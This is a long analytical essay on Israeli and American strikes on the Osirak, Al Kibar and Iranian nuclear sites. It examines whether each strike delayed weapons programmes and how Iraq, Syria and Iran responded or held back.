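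Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, gives the best-known account of this change. She concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme "that did not previously exist", while forcing Iraq to take a harder, slower technical route. She describes the programme as grossly inefficient, but finds that a decade later it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability.

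Writers often measure the programme's growth with Reiter's figures of 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. The first staff figure is plausible, since the UN experts counted around 500 scientists, engineers and technicians at Tuwaitha. The later figures are much less reliable. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave the same numbers on American television in 2003, and Reiter notes that Albright, who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think Hamza exaggerated. The sums also appear to be totals rather than annual budgets, so they do not show that annual spending rose 25-fold. The programme almost certainly grew a great deal, but the exact multiple is unreliable.

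### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had set Iraq back by as much as 15 years. In 1982, the Israeli strategist Shai Feldman had already credited it with buying time. Jeremy Tamsett later argued in more detail that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it met supply and engineering problems that it had not solved by 1991. UN inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War, so on this view a delay of a few years was enough to stop Iraq altogether.

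A delay of that kind would have been very valuable. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, Brands and Palkki (2011) conclude from the captured records that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offensive purposes. He hoped that an Iraqi bomb would cancel out Israel's and let him fight a long conventional war to retake Arab land. If Osirak would have given him a bomb by 1990, there is a strong argument for the raid.

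Reiter doubts that the reactor would have given Iraq a bomb. He collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made, which differ by a factor of eight. He puts the minimum for a bomb at 5 kg, which assumes an advanced design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | About 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | About 2 kg | 2.5 years |
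| France | About 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

These times assume nobody interfered. Reiter thinks somebody would have, because French technicians worked at the site every day and IAEA inspectors would have visited as often as every two weeks. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used up fuel faster than research would have, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped sending it once it noticed. France was also planning to switch to a fuel with only 7% uranium-235, which was useless for a bomb and less suited to making plutonium.

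Critics at the time replied that Iraq could get around inspections. It had kept inspectors out after the Iranian raid, and it could have blacked out the surveillance cameras by claiming a wartime emergency. Reiter answers that Iraq could not run the reactor without foreign technicians. This is persuasive for the early 1980s but less so for later years, since Iraq had agreed to let the French technicians inspect the site only until 1989. The argument also depends on France being willing to give up a valuable customer. Reiter's stronger point is that by 1991 Iraq still had not worked out how to build a reliable weapon. It had trouble with components such as the explosive lenses that compress the core, and would have had the same trouble whether it used plutonium or uranium.

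Richard Betts went further in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006). He found no evidence that the raid had delayed Iraq's bomb and thought the raid might have sped it up. Braut-Hegghammer stands between the two camps, because she accepts that Israel closed off an easier technical route. The main disagreement is over how committed Saddam was before June 1981, and therefore whether the raid disrupted a serious weapons programme or helped to create one.

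The evidence conflicts on when Iraq's weapons programme began. Reiter, relying on Hamza, reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. Imad Khadduri, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, says that the programme began only after the raid. Saddam clearly wanted a bomb by March 1979, when he spoke to colleagues of asking the Soviet Union for "only one weapon", but this doesn't show that he was funding a programme to make one. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, Braut-Hegghammer found the political drive behind the early programme "inconsistent at best". Saddam had also left his best nuclear physicist in prison, which suggests that the effort was not urgent.

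*Lessons for Israel from Captured Iraqi Nuclear Documents*, from the Israeli think tank JCFA, uses the same archive to argue the opposite. It says Saddam spoke often about nuclear weapons until the raid and then apparently stopped for seven or eight years. But in the recording from late 1981, he tells ministers that Iraq must not forget its need for a deterrent. His silence in the later records also proves little, because Iraq destroyed most of its papers on unconventional weapons to keep them from UN inspectors.

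Israel probably destroyed a reactor that would not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991, and gave Saddam a reason to fund a programme that might have produced one by the mid-1990s. *Attacking the Atom* finds that peacetime strikes cause a modest delay on average. This assessment of the raid is less favourable, but it depends on what France and Saddam would have done otherwise. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped the secret programme, but they happened because Iraq invaded Kuwait, which Israel could not have counted on in 1981.

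### The missiles of 1991

Iraq finally attacked Israel on 18 January 1991, the day after an American-led coalition began bombing Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait. Over the following weeks it fired about 40 Scuds with conventional warheads, which damaged about 4,000 buildings and injured several hundred people. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute essay, 20 people died, nearly all from heart attacks or misused gas masks.

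The usual explanation is that Saddam wanted Israel to retaliate. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and other Arab states in the coalition would have found it hard to stay if Israel had joined the fighting. Saddam's remarks at a meeting as the attacks began broadly support this. He said "Let us involve Israel in the fight" and talked about hurting "America's daughter". He does not mention Osirak in the published extract.

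Other evidence does connect the missile attacks to the 1981 raid. Iraq fired on Dimona, the site of Israel's own reactor, and an Iraqi record of wartime statements described this as revenge for the raid. Symbolism also played a part, as engineers filled one warhead aimed there with cement instead of explosives in honour of Palestinian stone-throwers. Al-Ayyubi, the officer who later carried out the missile attacks, writes in an entry for January 1990 in *Forty-Three Missiles on the Zionist Entity* that nothing had upset him more than the Arab world's inattention to the raid on the reactor.

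He describes a more immediate motive for targeting Dimona, however. In February 1991 American bombs hit the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed 405 people by his count. In the CIA's copy of the memoir, he recalls that the sight prompted him to ask his brigade commanders whether they could hit Dimona. His anger that day was about the shelter, though the Osirak raid may have made Dimona the natural target and certainly gave Iraq a way to justify the choice.

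The raid also affected Iraq's military preparations. In April 1990 Saddam publicly threatened to "make fire eat up half of Israel" if it attacked Iraq. In a conversation recorded in about 1993, al-Ayyubi told him that missile units had moved to western Iraq by 31 July 1990, two days before the invasion of Kuwait, and had cut their firing time from about 24 hours to four so that they could respond to an Israeli strike. So part of Iraq's purpose in building and positioning the missile force that later hit Israel was to deter or avenge another raid like the one on Osirak.

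Still, Iraq fired missiles at Israel in 1991 mainly because of the Gulf War. Israel had not attacked Iraq again, and Saddam fired only after the coalition attacked. He probably would have fired the missiles even without the Osirak raid, but probably not without the war over Kuwait.

Iraq's 1991 missile attacks on Israel also help to explain its restraint in 1981. In 1981 Iraq lacked missiles that could reach Israel's cities, and a fight with Israel would have distracted it from its war with Iran. By 1991 it had the missiles, and drawing Israel into the Gulf War might have split Iraq's enemies. It also had a large stock of chemical weapons, which Saddam expected to deter Israel from using nuclear ones. He told his advisers that Israel would probably answer conventional missiles in kind, and that Iraq would use its "other warheads" only if Israel did.

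### The four questions for Osirak

1. **Retaliation within weeks:** None by Iraq or by any ally on its behalf.
2. **Later retaliation:** Doubtful. Iraq described its fire on Dimona in 1991 as revenge for the raid, but it attacked Israel mainly to break up the coalition.
3. **Rebuilding:** Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. It began a larger enrichment programme in secret within months, and foreign governments and inspectors did not learn its full extent until after the Gulf War.
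4. **A wider war:** None grew out of the raid. The war of January 1991 came nine years and seven months later and was about Kuwait, so the strike counts as contained over that whole period.

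## Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's Al Kibar reactor

Syria was much better placed than Iraq to hit back at Israel. It borders Israel, and in 2007 it had missiles, chemical weapons and no other war to fight. Yet when Israel bombed the nearly finished Al Kibar reactor on 6 September, Syria announced that its air defences had driven the aircraft off, and it took no military action. Israeli officials kept quiet about the raid so that President Bashar al-Assad could pretend there had never been a reactor, and they credit their silence with preventing a war. They may be partly right, but Assad had other reasons to avoid a fight.

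### How Israel found the reactor

Assad's father, Hafez, tried to buy research reactors from Argentina and Russia in the 1990s, but American pressure stopped both sales. Bashar took power in 2000 and turned to North Korea. Herzog (2018), in *Israel's 2007 Strike on Syrian Nuclear Reactor*, writes that Syria had been building the reactor for about five years before Israel found out. In 2004, when Herzog was an aide to Israel's defence minister, the head of military intelligence dismissed a report that Syria was working on nuclear weapons, partly because the idea seemed "illogical".

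Syria also hid the project well. Assad gave it to General Mohammed Suleiman, who worked outside the normal defence establishment. Suleiman feared that Israel was intercepting electronic messages, so he sent his papers by motorcycle courier in wax-sealed envelopes, according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad’s nuclear secrets* (2026). Technical staff learned only what their tasks required, and even senior officers did not know about the reactor.

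In 2006 Israeli military intelligence began to suspect a large, isolated building near the Euphrates. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, doubted that Syria had the skills to build a reactor, according to *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022), which cites interviews with Ehud Olmert, then prime minister, and Amos Yadlin, then head of military intelligence. Mossad agents settled the question in March 2007 by copying files from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was in Vienna for an IAEA meeting.

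For *The Silent Strike*, the fullest early account of the affair, Makovsky (2012) interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials. He writes that the files included roughly three dozen photographs taken inside the building, showing North Korean workers and a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, a model that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years.

American officials publicly described the same kind of reactor in April 2008. A former director at Syria's military research centre said in August 2026 that North Korea had provided the most important part of the expertise and design. According to some accounts, Iran helped pay for it, but neither the American government nor the IAEA has confirmed this. The IAEA has also not determined North Korea's role. According to AFP's *Secret Assad era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026), IAEA director general Rafael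 Grossi said he currently had no instructions to investigate the alleged connection further.

### Bush's refusal to strike

Israel first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. Olmert thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the Americans, and an American strike would also warn Iran. The Mossad's director took the photographs to Washington in April 2007, and the CIA compared them with satellite images. A CIA team set up to challenge the finding concluded, "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor."

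Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told President George W. Bush that he could think of no use for the reactor except in a weapons programme. But his analysts had only "low confidence" that it belonged to one, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a warhead. Bush did not think he could defend an attack on that basis four years after the United States had invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

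Bush's advisers also worried about escalation. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared a war with both Syria and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Israel had fought in 2006. Rice and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, later recalled that intelligence officials doubted Israel's army could cope with such a war, according to *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria*, which Yadlin co-wrote for INSS, an Israeli think tank. Vice-President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to strike but had little support. Participants argued about the deliberations for years. In *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011), Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had taken part, rejected as revisionist an account by the journalist Bob Woodward that faulted Cheney's judgement.

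On 13 July Bush told Olmert that he preferred to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it. Olmert refused because he expected Assad to stall until the reactor was running, when bombing it could spread radioactive material into the Euphrates. Exposure would also have prevented a quiet strike, since Assad could hardly deny the existence of a reactor that Bush had just made public. Bush did not try to stop Israel. Abrams (2013), in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, recalls that Bush told his staff to drop the diplomatic plans and keep absolutely silent.

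### A strike that Assad could deny

Israel's plan depended on a guess about how Assad would react. Psychologists who had profiled him for years thought he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by claiming credit. Israeli officials wanted to leave him this way out, which they called a "zone of denial". Assad had kept Syria's forces out of the 2006 war in Lebanon, which suggested that he did not want to fight Israel. Retaliation would also draw attention to a reactor that Syria had illegally hidden from inspectors, and to his failure to defend it.

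For this to work, the strike had to be small. The air force prepared a wide attack and a narrow one, nicknamed Fat Shkedi and Skinny Shkedi after its commander, Eliezer Shkedi. Planners also considered a ground raid by special forces. When Ehud Barak became defence minister in June, he objected that one plan he was shown could be done quietly but might leave the reactor standing, while the other would destroy it but probably start a war, and he told the planners to try again. He also wanted more time to prepare the army for war, though several colleagues suspected he was waiting for Olmert to lose office so that he could take the credit.

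Few people knew about the plan. Members of the group that met at Olmert's residence most Fridays signed secrecy agreements, as did the ministers he briefed. Israel told the United States and Britain's foreign intelligence service that it was preparing to strike, but not exactly when. On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The security cabinet met the next day, and the military chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, urged an attack that night. He thought the risk of war was low. Yadlin agreed that it was, as long as Israel stayed silent and did not embarrass Assad. The cabinet approved the strike with one abstention, and its resolution acknowledged that the strike might lead to war.

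Eight fighters took off shortly before midnight, flew up the Mediterranean coast and turned east along the Syrian-Turkish border, jamming Syria's air defences. The pilots had orders not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless they interfered with the mission. At about 12:45 a.m. they dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor. Makovsky puts the number of workers killed at between ten and about three dozen. Olmert followed the raid from an underground command centre that would have been his bunker if Syria had responded.

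### How the silence held

Syria's state news agency reported the next day that Israeli aircraft had dropped munitions on empty land, harming nobody. Three weeks later Assad told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building, and that Syria kept the right to retaliate, though not necessarily "bomb for bomb". Syria's ambassador to the United Nations continued to insist that Israel had bombed nothing. These accounts contradicted each other, but none mentioned a reactor. Andrew Tabler, an American Syria specialist who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that people there believed the government.

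Israel also worked to keep other governments quiet. It briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to speak to the Russians. In Washington, Cheney wanted to reveal North Korea's part in the project, but Rice was negotiating with North Korea over its nuclear programme and persuaded Bush to stay quiet, as Israel had asked. Israel therefore depended on the silence of at least four other governments, including Russia, which was close to Assad.

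The secret lasted less than eight months. As retaliation came to seem less likely and details leaked, Bush asked Olmert for permission to brief Congress, and in April 2008 American officials showed the press photographs of the reactor. Syria kept denying that it had built a reactor, and Israel still did not claim the raid. The Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* notes that military censors stopped Israeli journalists from reporting Israel's role. The Jewish Ledger reported that when Makovsky's article appeared in 2012, Ashkenazi told a conference that he had read in the newspaper about an attack on "some Syrian reactor" and didn't know what people were talking about.

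Israel acknowledged the raid on 21 March 2018, more than ten years later. Gadi Eisenkot, by then the military chief of staff, called the raid a message to Israel's future enemies, according to Jewish News' *Israel confirms it carried out strikes on ‘Syrian nuclear reactor’ site*. Israel's long silence weakened that message, although Assad knew who had carried out the raid and most interested governments probably did too.

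### Why denial suited Syria

Syria belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA required it to declare nuclear material and facilities. If Assad had admitted that Israel had destroyed a reactor, he would also have been admitting that Syria had broken that agreement. He would have had to explain North Korea's presence, and to tell Syrians why their country had failed to protect such an important site.

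Assad could have retaliated without admitting that the site was a reactor. He told the BBC that Israel had bombed a military building, and a state may retaliate for that. But Israel and the United States had photographs of the inside of the reactor and would have had every reason to publish them once missiles were landing in Israel. Retaliation would probably have left him unable to keep denying that it was a reactor.

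Syria then began removing the evidence. Satellite images showed large-scale work at the site by the end of October 2007, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). Syria allowed inspectors to visit once, in June 2008. Olli Heinonen, who took part, told Makovsky that the Syrians had cleaned up the site first. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed natural uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. The IAEA also found that Syria had tried to buy pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite. Syria said these were for civilian, non-nuclear purposes, but they could also have been used in a reactor.

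In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The following month its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council. Assad's denial did not prevent the finding, but it delayed it until almost four years after the raid, long after Syria might have felt pressed to respond.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

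Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government gave the IAEA the access he had refused. In July 2026 it told the agency about a site that Syria had never declared. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there, and Al-Monitor (2026) reported that 55 tonnes of it was in fuel rods. At Al Kibar, excavation uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the agency also identified a fuel fabrication plant and a site connected to "planned reprocessing activities".

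This partly answers the doubts of American analysts, who hesitated in 2007 because they could not find a reprocessing plant. Syria apparently did mean to reprocess fuel, though the agency has not said that Syria ever ran such a plant or separated any plutonium. Murphy (2026), in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, reported that Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making weapons material, but cautioned that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". The agency's board closed the case on 9 September 2026.

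Israel destroyed the reactor but not its uranium supply, which Syria kept hidden through more than a decade of civil war. Yadlin has said that Israel expected any uranium to lose its value once the reactor was gone. He seems to have been right, because natural uranium cannot be used in a bomb without enrichment or a reactor, and nobody has found a second Syrian reactor.

### When silence limits escalation

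Governments have often kept each other's military secrets. In *Secret Wars*, Carson (2018) finds that when powers covertly joined foreign wars, rival powers almost always detected the intervention but sometimes helped to hide it. In the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to serve in air combat and anti-aircraft units. American intelligence soon noticed, and the US government kept their involvement secret.

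Carson's explanation is that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. Publicity would have strengthened the people at home who wanted to hit back harder. By hiding its role, the intervening state also signalled to its rival that it did not intend to go further. On this theory, keeping a conflict limited requires that the attacked government be free to ignore the attack, even if it knows who was responsible. Ignoring it becomes much harder once the attacker boasts.

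The theory was built for interventions in wars, so it applies to a single air raid only by analogy. Goddard's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020) collects several reviews of the book. John Schuessler credits Carson with explaining 12 of his 16 cases but sees a tension in the argument, because leaders should not have to work so hard to avoid a larger war if it would be so bad for everyone. Dan Reiter points out that the size of the mission limits what a state can hide. China could not have rescued North Korea in 1950 with a force small enough to deny.

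Al Kibar fits the theory well because denial was unusually easy. Syria had hidden the reactor from its people and most of its officers, so few Syrians knew what there was to avenge. The site was remote, one night's bombing destroyed it, and Syria controlled access to the ruins. Israel made no public claim, and the other governments that knew kept quiet for the first months. The target's secrecy was especially important. If Syria had declared the reactor and opened it to inspectors, its destruction would have been obvious to everyone, and Israel's silence would have achieved much less.

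### Other reasons for Syria's restraint

Yadlin (2018), in *The Begin Doctrine*, says that Israel avoided a war in 2007 thanks to its "wise" decision not to claim responsibility. He helped devise that policy and told the cabinet it would work, so he is not a neutral judge. Nearly all the detailed evidence about Assad's thinking comes from Israelis and Americans who were guessing. No Syrian record comparable to Saddam Hussein's tapes has become public.

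Another obvious explanation for Syria's restraint is military weakness. Syria could certainly have hurt Israel, so its reasons for holding back differed from Iraq's in 1981. But Assad had good reason to think that a full war would go badly, because Israel's aircraft had just jammed Syria's air defences, crossed the country and returned without loss.

The 2006 Lebanon war could have made Assad more or less willing to retaliate. Yadlin thinks Hezbollah's performance had given Syria confidence, and some American officials agreed that Israel looked weaker after the war. Olmert drew the opposite lesson, because Hezbollah had not openly fired at Israel since the war ended. Assad's behaviour is probably the most useful evidence from 2006. He stayed out of the war even though Israel was openly attacking his ally next door, which suggests that he wanted to avoid fighting Israel whether or not an Israeli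 attack could be denied.

Assad may also have feared a larger Israeli attack. Israel had prepared plans for a wider war, and Barak insisted that the army must clearly win any such war. Syria could not have known the details, but both armies had been building up troops and holding exercises around the Golan Heights for months. Any missile fired at Israel would have given Israel a reason to attack the forces that kept Assad in power.

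The prospect of peace talks with Israel gave Assad another reason for restraint. In April 2007 he had told Turkey's prime minister that he was willing to hold such talks in secret, and indirect talks began in February 2008. On 1 August 2008 gunmen shot General Suleiman dead at his seaside home, in an operation that Israel did not acknowledge for 18 years. The American embassy in Damascus reported that the Syrian government might be reluctant to accuse Israel while the talks continued. According to a later cable, the killing had divided the leadership, and some wanted to end the talks if Israel was responsible. The talks continued until Israel's war in Gaza that December.

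Assad did not retaliate even after the United States publicly revealed the reactor in April 2008, which counts somewhat against the Israeli account. But by then seven months had passed, Israel had still not claimed the raid, and such a late response would have looked strange. Israel's admission in 2018 is an even weaker test, because Assad was in the middle of a civil war. Neither episode shows what he would have done if Israel had announced the raid the next morning, as it did after Osirak.

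Assad was probably inclined to avoid a war anyway, and the silence made that choice easier for him. Israeli officials thought the risk of war was low but real, and silence was a simple way to reduce it. The case does not show that deniability can restrain a government that wants to fight or feels it must.

### The four questions for Al Kibar

1. **Retaliation within weeks:** None by Syria or by any ally on its behalf.
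2. **Later retaliation:** None is known. Assad reserved the right to respond but does not appear to have used it, even after the United States exposed the reactor.
3. **Rebuilding:** Syria built no known replacement. It hid its uranium and fuel plant from inspectors, and American officials said in 2008 that North Korean help had continued after the raid. The IAEA has not established when Syria made the fuel rods.
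4. **A wider war:** None grew out of the raid. Israel bombed other Syrian weapons sites during the civil war, but in separate disputes, so the strike counts as contained over the 17 years and three months until Assad fell.

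## The June 2025 strikes on Iran and Iran's two responses

Iran could retaliate much more forcefully than Iraq or Syria, and its nuclear programme was too large to destroy in one night. Israel bombed the country for twelve days, starting on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three nuclear sites in the early hours of 22 June and then stopped. Iran responded very differently to the two attacks, which people often treat as one. It fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel but fewer than 20 at the United States, all aimed at a base that the Americans had almost emptied.

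### Israel's campaign

American and Iranian diplomats were due to meet on 15 June, but Iran called off the talks immediately after the attack. The IAEA's board had just declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* (2025), published on the first day of the war, cites an IAEA warning that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs.

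Israel described the campaign as pre-emption against an imminent nuclear threat. But *Twelve days that shook the region* (2025), by the global conflict monitor ACLED, notes that American intelligence and the IAEA had both recently concluded that Iran had not decided to restart the weapons programme it halted in 2003. If they were right, the campaign was preventive, like the raids of 1981 and 2007, though much larger. ACLED counted almost 360 Israeli attacks across 27 provinces.

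The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* reconstructs the campaign from open sources. The opening attacks began at around 3 a.m., involved about 200 fighter jets and hit more than 100 targets. The attacks killed Iran's three most senior military officers and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, which operates Iran's ballistic missiles. Israel deliberately spared the political leadership. Israeli agents had smuggled small drones into Iran, and these helped disable radars and air defences. Israeli aircraft then flew over Tehran almost at will, and Israel lost no crewed aircraft in the war. By the end of the war, Israel had killed more than 30 senior commanders and at least 11 nuclear scientists, according to ACLED.

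At Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, Israel destroyed the above-ground plant where Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. It also cut off the electricity and damaged the underground centrifuge halls. At Isfahan it hit plants for converting uranium and processing uranium metal. It bombed workshops in Tehran and Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and several sites that it linked to weapons research. On 19 June it broke open the containment dome of an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, which might have let Iran produce plutonium.

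Iran had built its Fordow enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, beyond the reach of Israel's most powerful penetrating bombs, which can get through only about 30 metres of earth. Israel left the plant alone until the United States had bombed it, and then attacked the access roads and one of the entrances.

As the war went on, Israel increasingly struck targets outside Iran's nuclear program. It bombed gas and oil facilities from 14 June in response to Iranian missile fire, and later hit the state broadcaster, police headquarters and units that suppress protest. On 23 June it struck Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners, and killed more than 70 people. Regime change was not an official aim, but ACLED notes that some Israeli officials called it desirable. Iran's leaders therefore had little reason to think that Israel would stop once it had disabled the centrifuges.

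### The American raid

Seven B-2 stealth bombers flew 18 hours from the United States while others headed west over the Pacific as decoys. The seven carried the GBU-57, a bomb of about 13.6 tonnes that is the largest conventional penetrating weapon in service and had never been used in combat. Six dropped 12 bombs on Fordow and the seventh dropped two on Natanz. A submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at buildings in Isfahan. The bombs and missiles all struck within 25 minutes of each other. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he knew of no shot fired at the bombers on the way in or out.

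Caine and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, described the operation at a press conference a few hours later. In the transcript, published by Iran Watch as *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), Hegseth said that the raid had not targeted Iranian troops or the Iranian people, was not about regime change and was "intentionally limited" in scope. He also repeated President Trump's threat to meet any retaliation with far greater force. American officials were privately sending Iran the same message through several channels.

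The raid used about 75 guided weapons in all. Israel used about 4,300 over its twelve days.

### Iran's missiles and drones against Israel

Iran retaliated heavily against Israel. The Times of Israel's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting* reports the Israeli military's estimate that Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones. The Alma Center, an Israeli research institute, counted 525 missiles in its *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front*.

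Israeli and American defences stopped most of them. Israel's defence ministry said 86% of the ballistic missiles and 99% of the drones were intercepted, Binnie reports in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*. At that rate, more than 70 of the 525 ballistic missiles were not intercepted. Some fell on open ground. The Alma Center says that between 50 and 60 struck the Israeli home front, and that just eight of them caused all the deaths. Because so few missiles caused the deaths, the toll could easily have been several times higher or close to zero, so it is a poor measure of what Iran intended.

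ACLED counts at least 28 people killed in Israel, all but one of them civilians. Yeni Safak (2025) gives 29 dead and 3,491 injured, though the injured include people who hurt themselves running for shelter or suffered psychological trauma. Israeli authorities evacuated nearly 11,000 residents from their homes and received more than 38,000 reports of damage. Missiles hit a power station, an oil refinery in Haifa and a university, and one fell near Microsoft's office in Beersheba. At least three times, Iran fired cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, at populated places. For comparison, more than 600 days of fire from Gaza, Lebanon and Yemen had killed just over 40 Israeli civilians.

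Iran suffered far more casualties. Its health ministry reported 627 deaths and at least 4,870 injuries. Human rights organisations counted more than 1,100 dead and identified about 440 of them as civilians. The gap may partly reflect how each counted soldiers, but neither total is certain.

Israel and Iran kept firing until the ceasefire was due to begin on the morning of 24 June. Iran launched several more missiles after that, and Israel bombed a radar site near Tehran in reply. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then agreed to Trump's request to stop.

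### The attack on Al Udeid

Iran answered the American raid less than two days later. On the evening of 23 June it fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East and the forward headquarters for American forces in the region. About 10,000 people normally work there, but that evening the base had roughly 44 American soldiers and two Patriot air defence batteries. The United States had moved most of its aircraft away days earlier and brought in extra Patriots from Japan and South Korea.

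Accounts differ on whether Iran warned Qatar before attacking the American base there. Trump publicly thanked Iran for "early notice", according to The National's *Iran warned US before attack on American base in Qatar, Trump says* (2025). The Jerusalem Post reported that night that a regional source had told Reuters that Iran informed Washington through two diplomatic channels some hours ahead, and also informed Qatar. Two days later Trump claimed that the Iranians had asked whether one o'clock would suit him. But Qatar's foreign ministry spokesman, Majed Al-Ansari, told Salem, in *How Qatar defused Iran’s attack on the largest US-run base*, that Iran did not warn his government directly. Qatar knew only that Iran had said months before that it would treat bases hosting American forces as legitimate targets if the United States attacked. Qatar's own radar and intelligence made the target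 clear about an hour before the attack.

The United States certainly knew about the attack in advance. Qatar had reason to deny any advance arrangement, because agreeing to a missile attack on its own territory would look bad. Its denial is still compatible with Trump's account if Iran warned only the Americans.

The two governments also disagree about the number of missiles. Trump said 14. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the number matched the number of bombs dropped on its nuclear sites, which was also 14, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*. Al-Ansari said 19, of which seven were shot down over the Gulf, 11 were shot down over Doha and one landed on the base. If he is right, Iran fired more missiles than the one per bomb it claimed. The claim would have served its purpose either way, because Iran used it to tell Washington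 that it considered the matter settled.

The attack hurt nobody, and American officials at first said their defences had succeeded and it had done hardly any damage. Eighteen days later the Pentagon confirmed that one missile had hit the base. Satellite pictures suggest that it destroyed a dome housing a $15 million communications terminal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June*.

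Trump could have used Iran's attack to justify carrying out his threat, but he did not. He called the attack "very weak". Axios' *No casualties reported after Iran missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar* (2025) quotes a White House official as saying, "We want a deal and don't want any more war". RNZ's *These strikes look like an Iranian escalation. They're likely the opposite* notes that early in the conflict Trump had made American casualties his condition for hitting back, so Iran knew it had to avoid causing them.

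Qatar came closer to retaliating than the United States did. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al-Thani, said the next day that the armed forces had studied ways to respond, according to the Qatari foreign ministry's *Prime Minister and Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025). Al-Ansari said that officials were discussing retaliation when Washington called about a truce. Iran had attacked two states by targeting an American base in Qatar, but it had made arrangements with only one of them. Iran's president called the emir of Qatar the next day to express regret.

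Trump announced the ceasefire nearly five hours after the attack. He had told the emir that Israel was willing to stop and asked him to persuade Iran to agree. Vice-President JD Vance spoke to the prime minister while Qatar's chief negotiator spoke to the Iranians.

The attack on Al Udeid probably removed an obstacle to the ceasefire, since Iran could hardly have accepted a truce the day after an unanswered American bombing. But the war was already winding down. Parry, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition*, cite reports that Israel meant to work through its remaining targets within days, and describe senior Iranians, including the former president Hassan Rouhani, lobbying for concessions to end the fighting. All three governments had reasons to stop that Monday regardless of the attack.

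### How announced retaliation works

In announced retaliation, a state signals the timing or target of its response beforehand so that it can show it acted while limiting the damage. This suits a government that has to be seen to respond but fears the consequences. It sends a warning through an intermediary, or by moving launchers where satellites will see them. The enemy clears the target and readies its defences, so the missiles hurt few people or none, and each side then describes the attack to its own public as it likes. On 23 June the Revolutionary Guards claimed "a powerful and devastating missile attack", as quoted in Al-Monitor's *Trump announces Iran-Israel ceasefire as IRGC targets Qatar's Al-Udeid* (2025). Trump called the same attack weak, and neither had much to gain by correcting the other.

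Denial had made it easier for Assad to do nothing after the Al Kibar raid. Iran's leaders could not deny the bombing of Fordow because Trump announced it that same night, so they needed a visible response.

Tallis (2025), in *Chicken Versus Bumper Cars in Conflict Escalation*, compares such attacks to bumper cars, where neither driver expects to get hurt. He contrasts them with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race at each other and the one more willing to crash wins. He classes the Al Udeid attack as bumper cars and Iran's missile attacks on Israel that month as chicken. The bumper-car method relies heavily on the other side's air defences. Iran could risk firing real missiles at Al Udeid because it expected the Patriots to stop them.

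Tallis also describes how this can go wrong. A missile may get through and kill enough people to force a response. The defender may not realise that the attacker is holding back. If a state fires harmless salvos too often, its enemies may decide that it can't fire any other kind.

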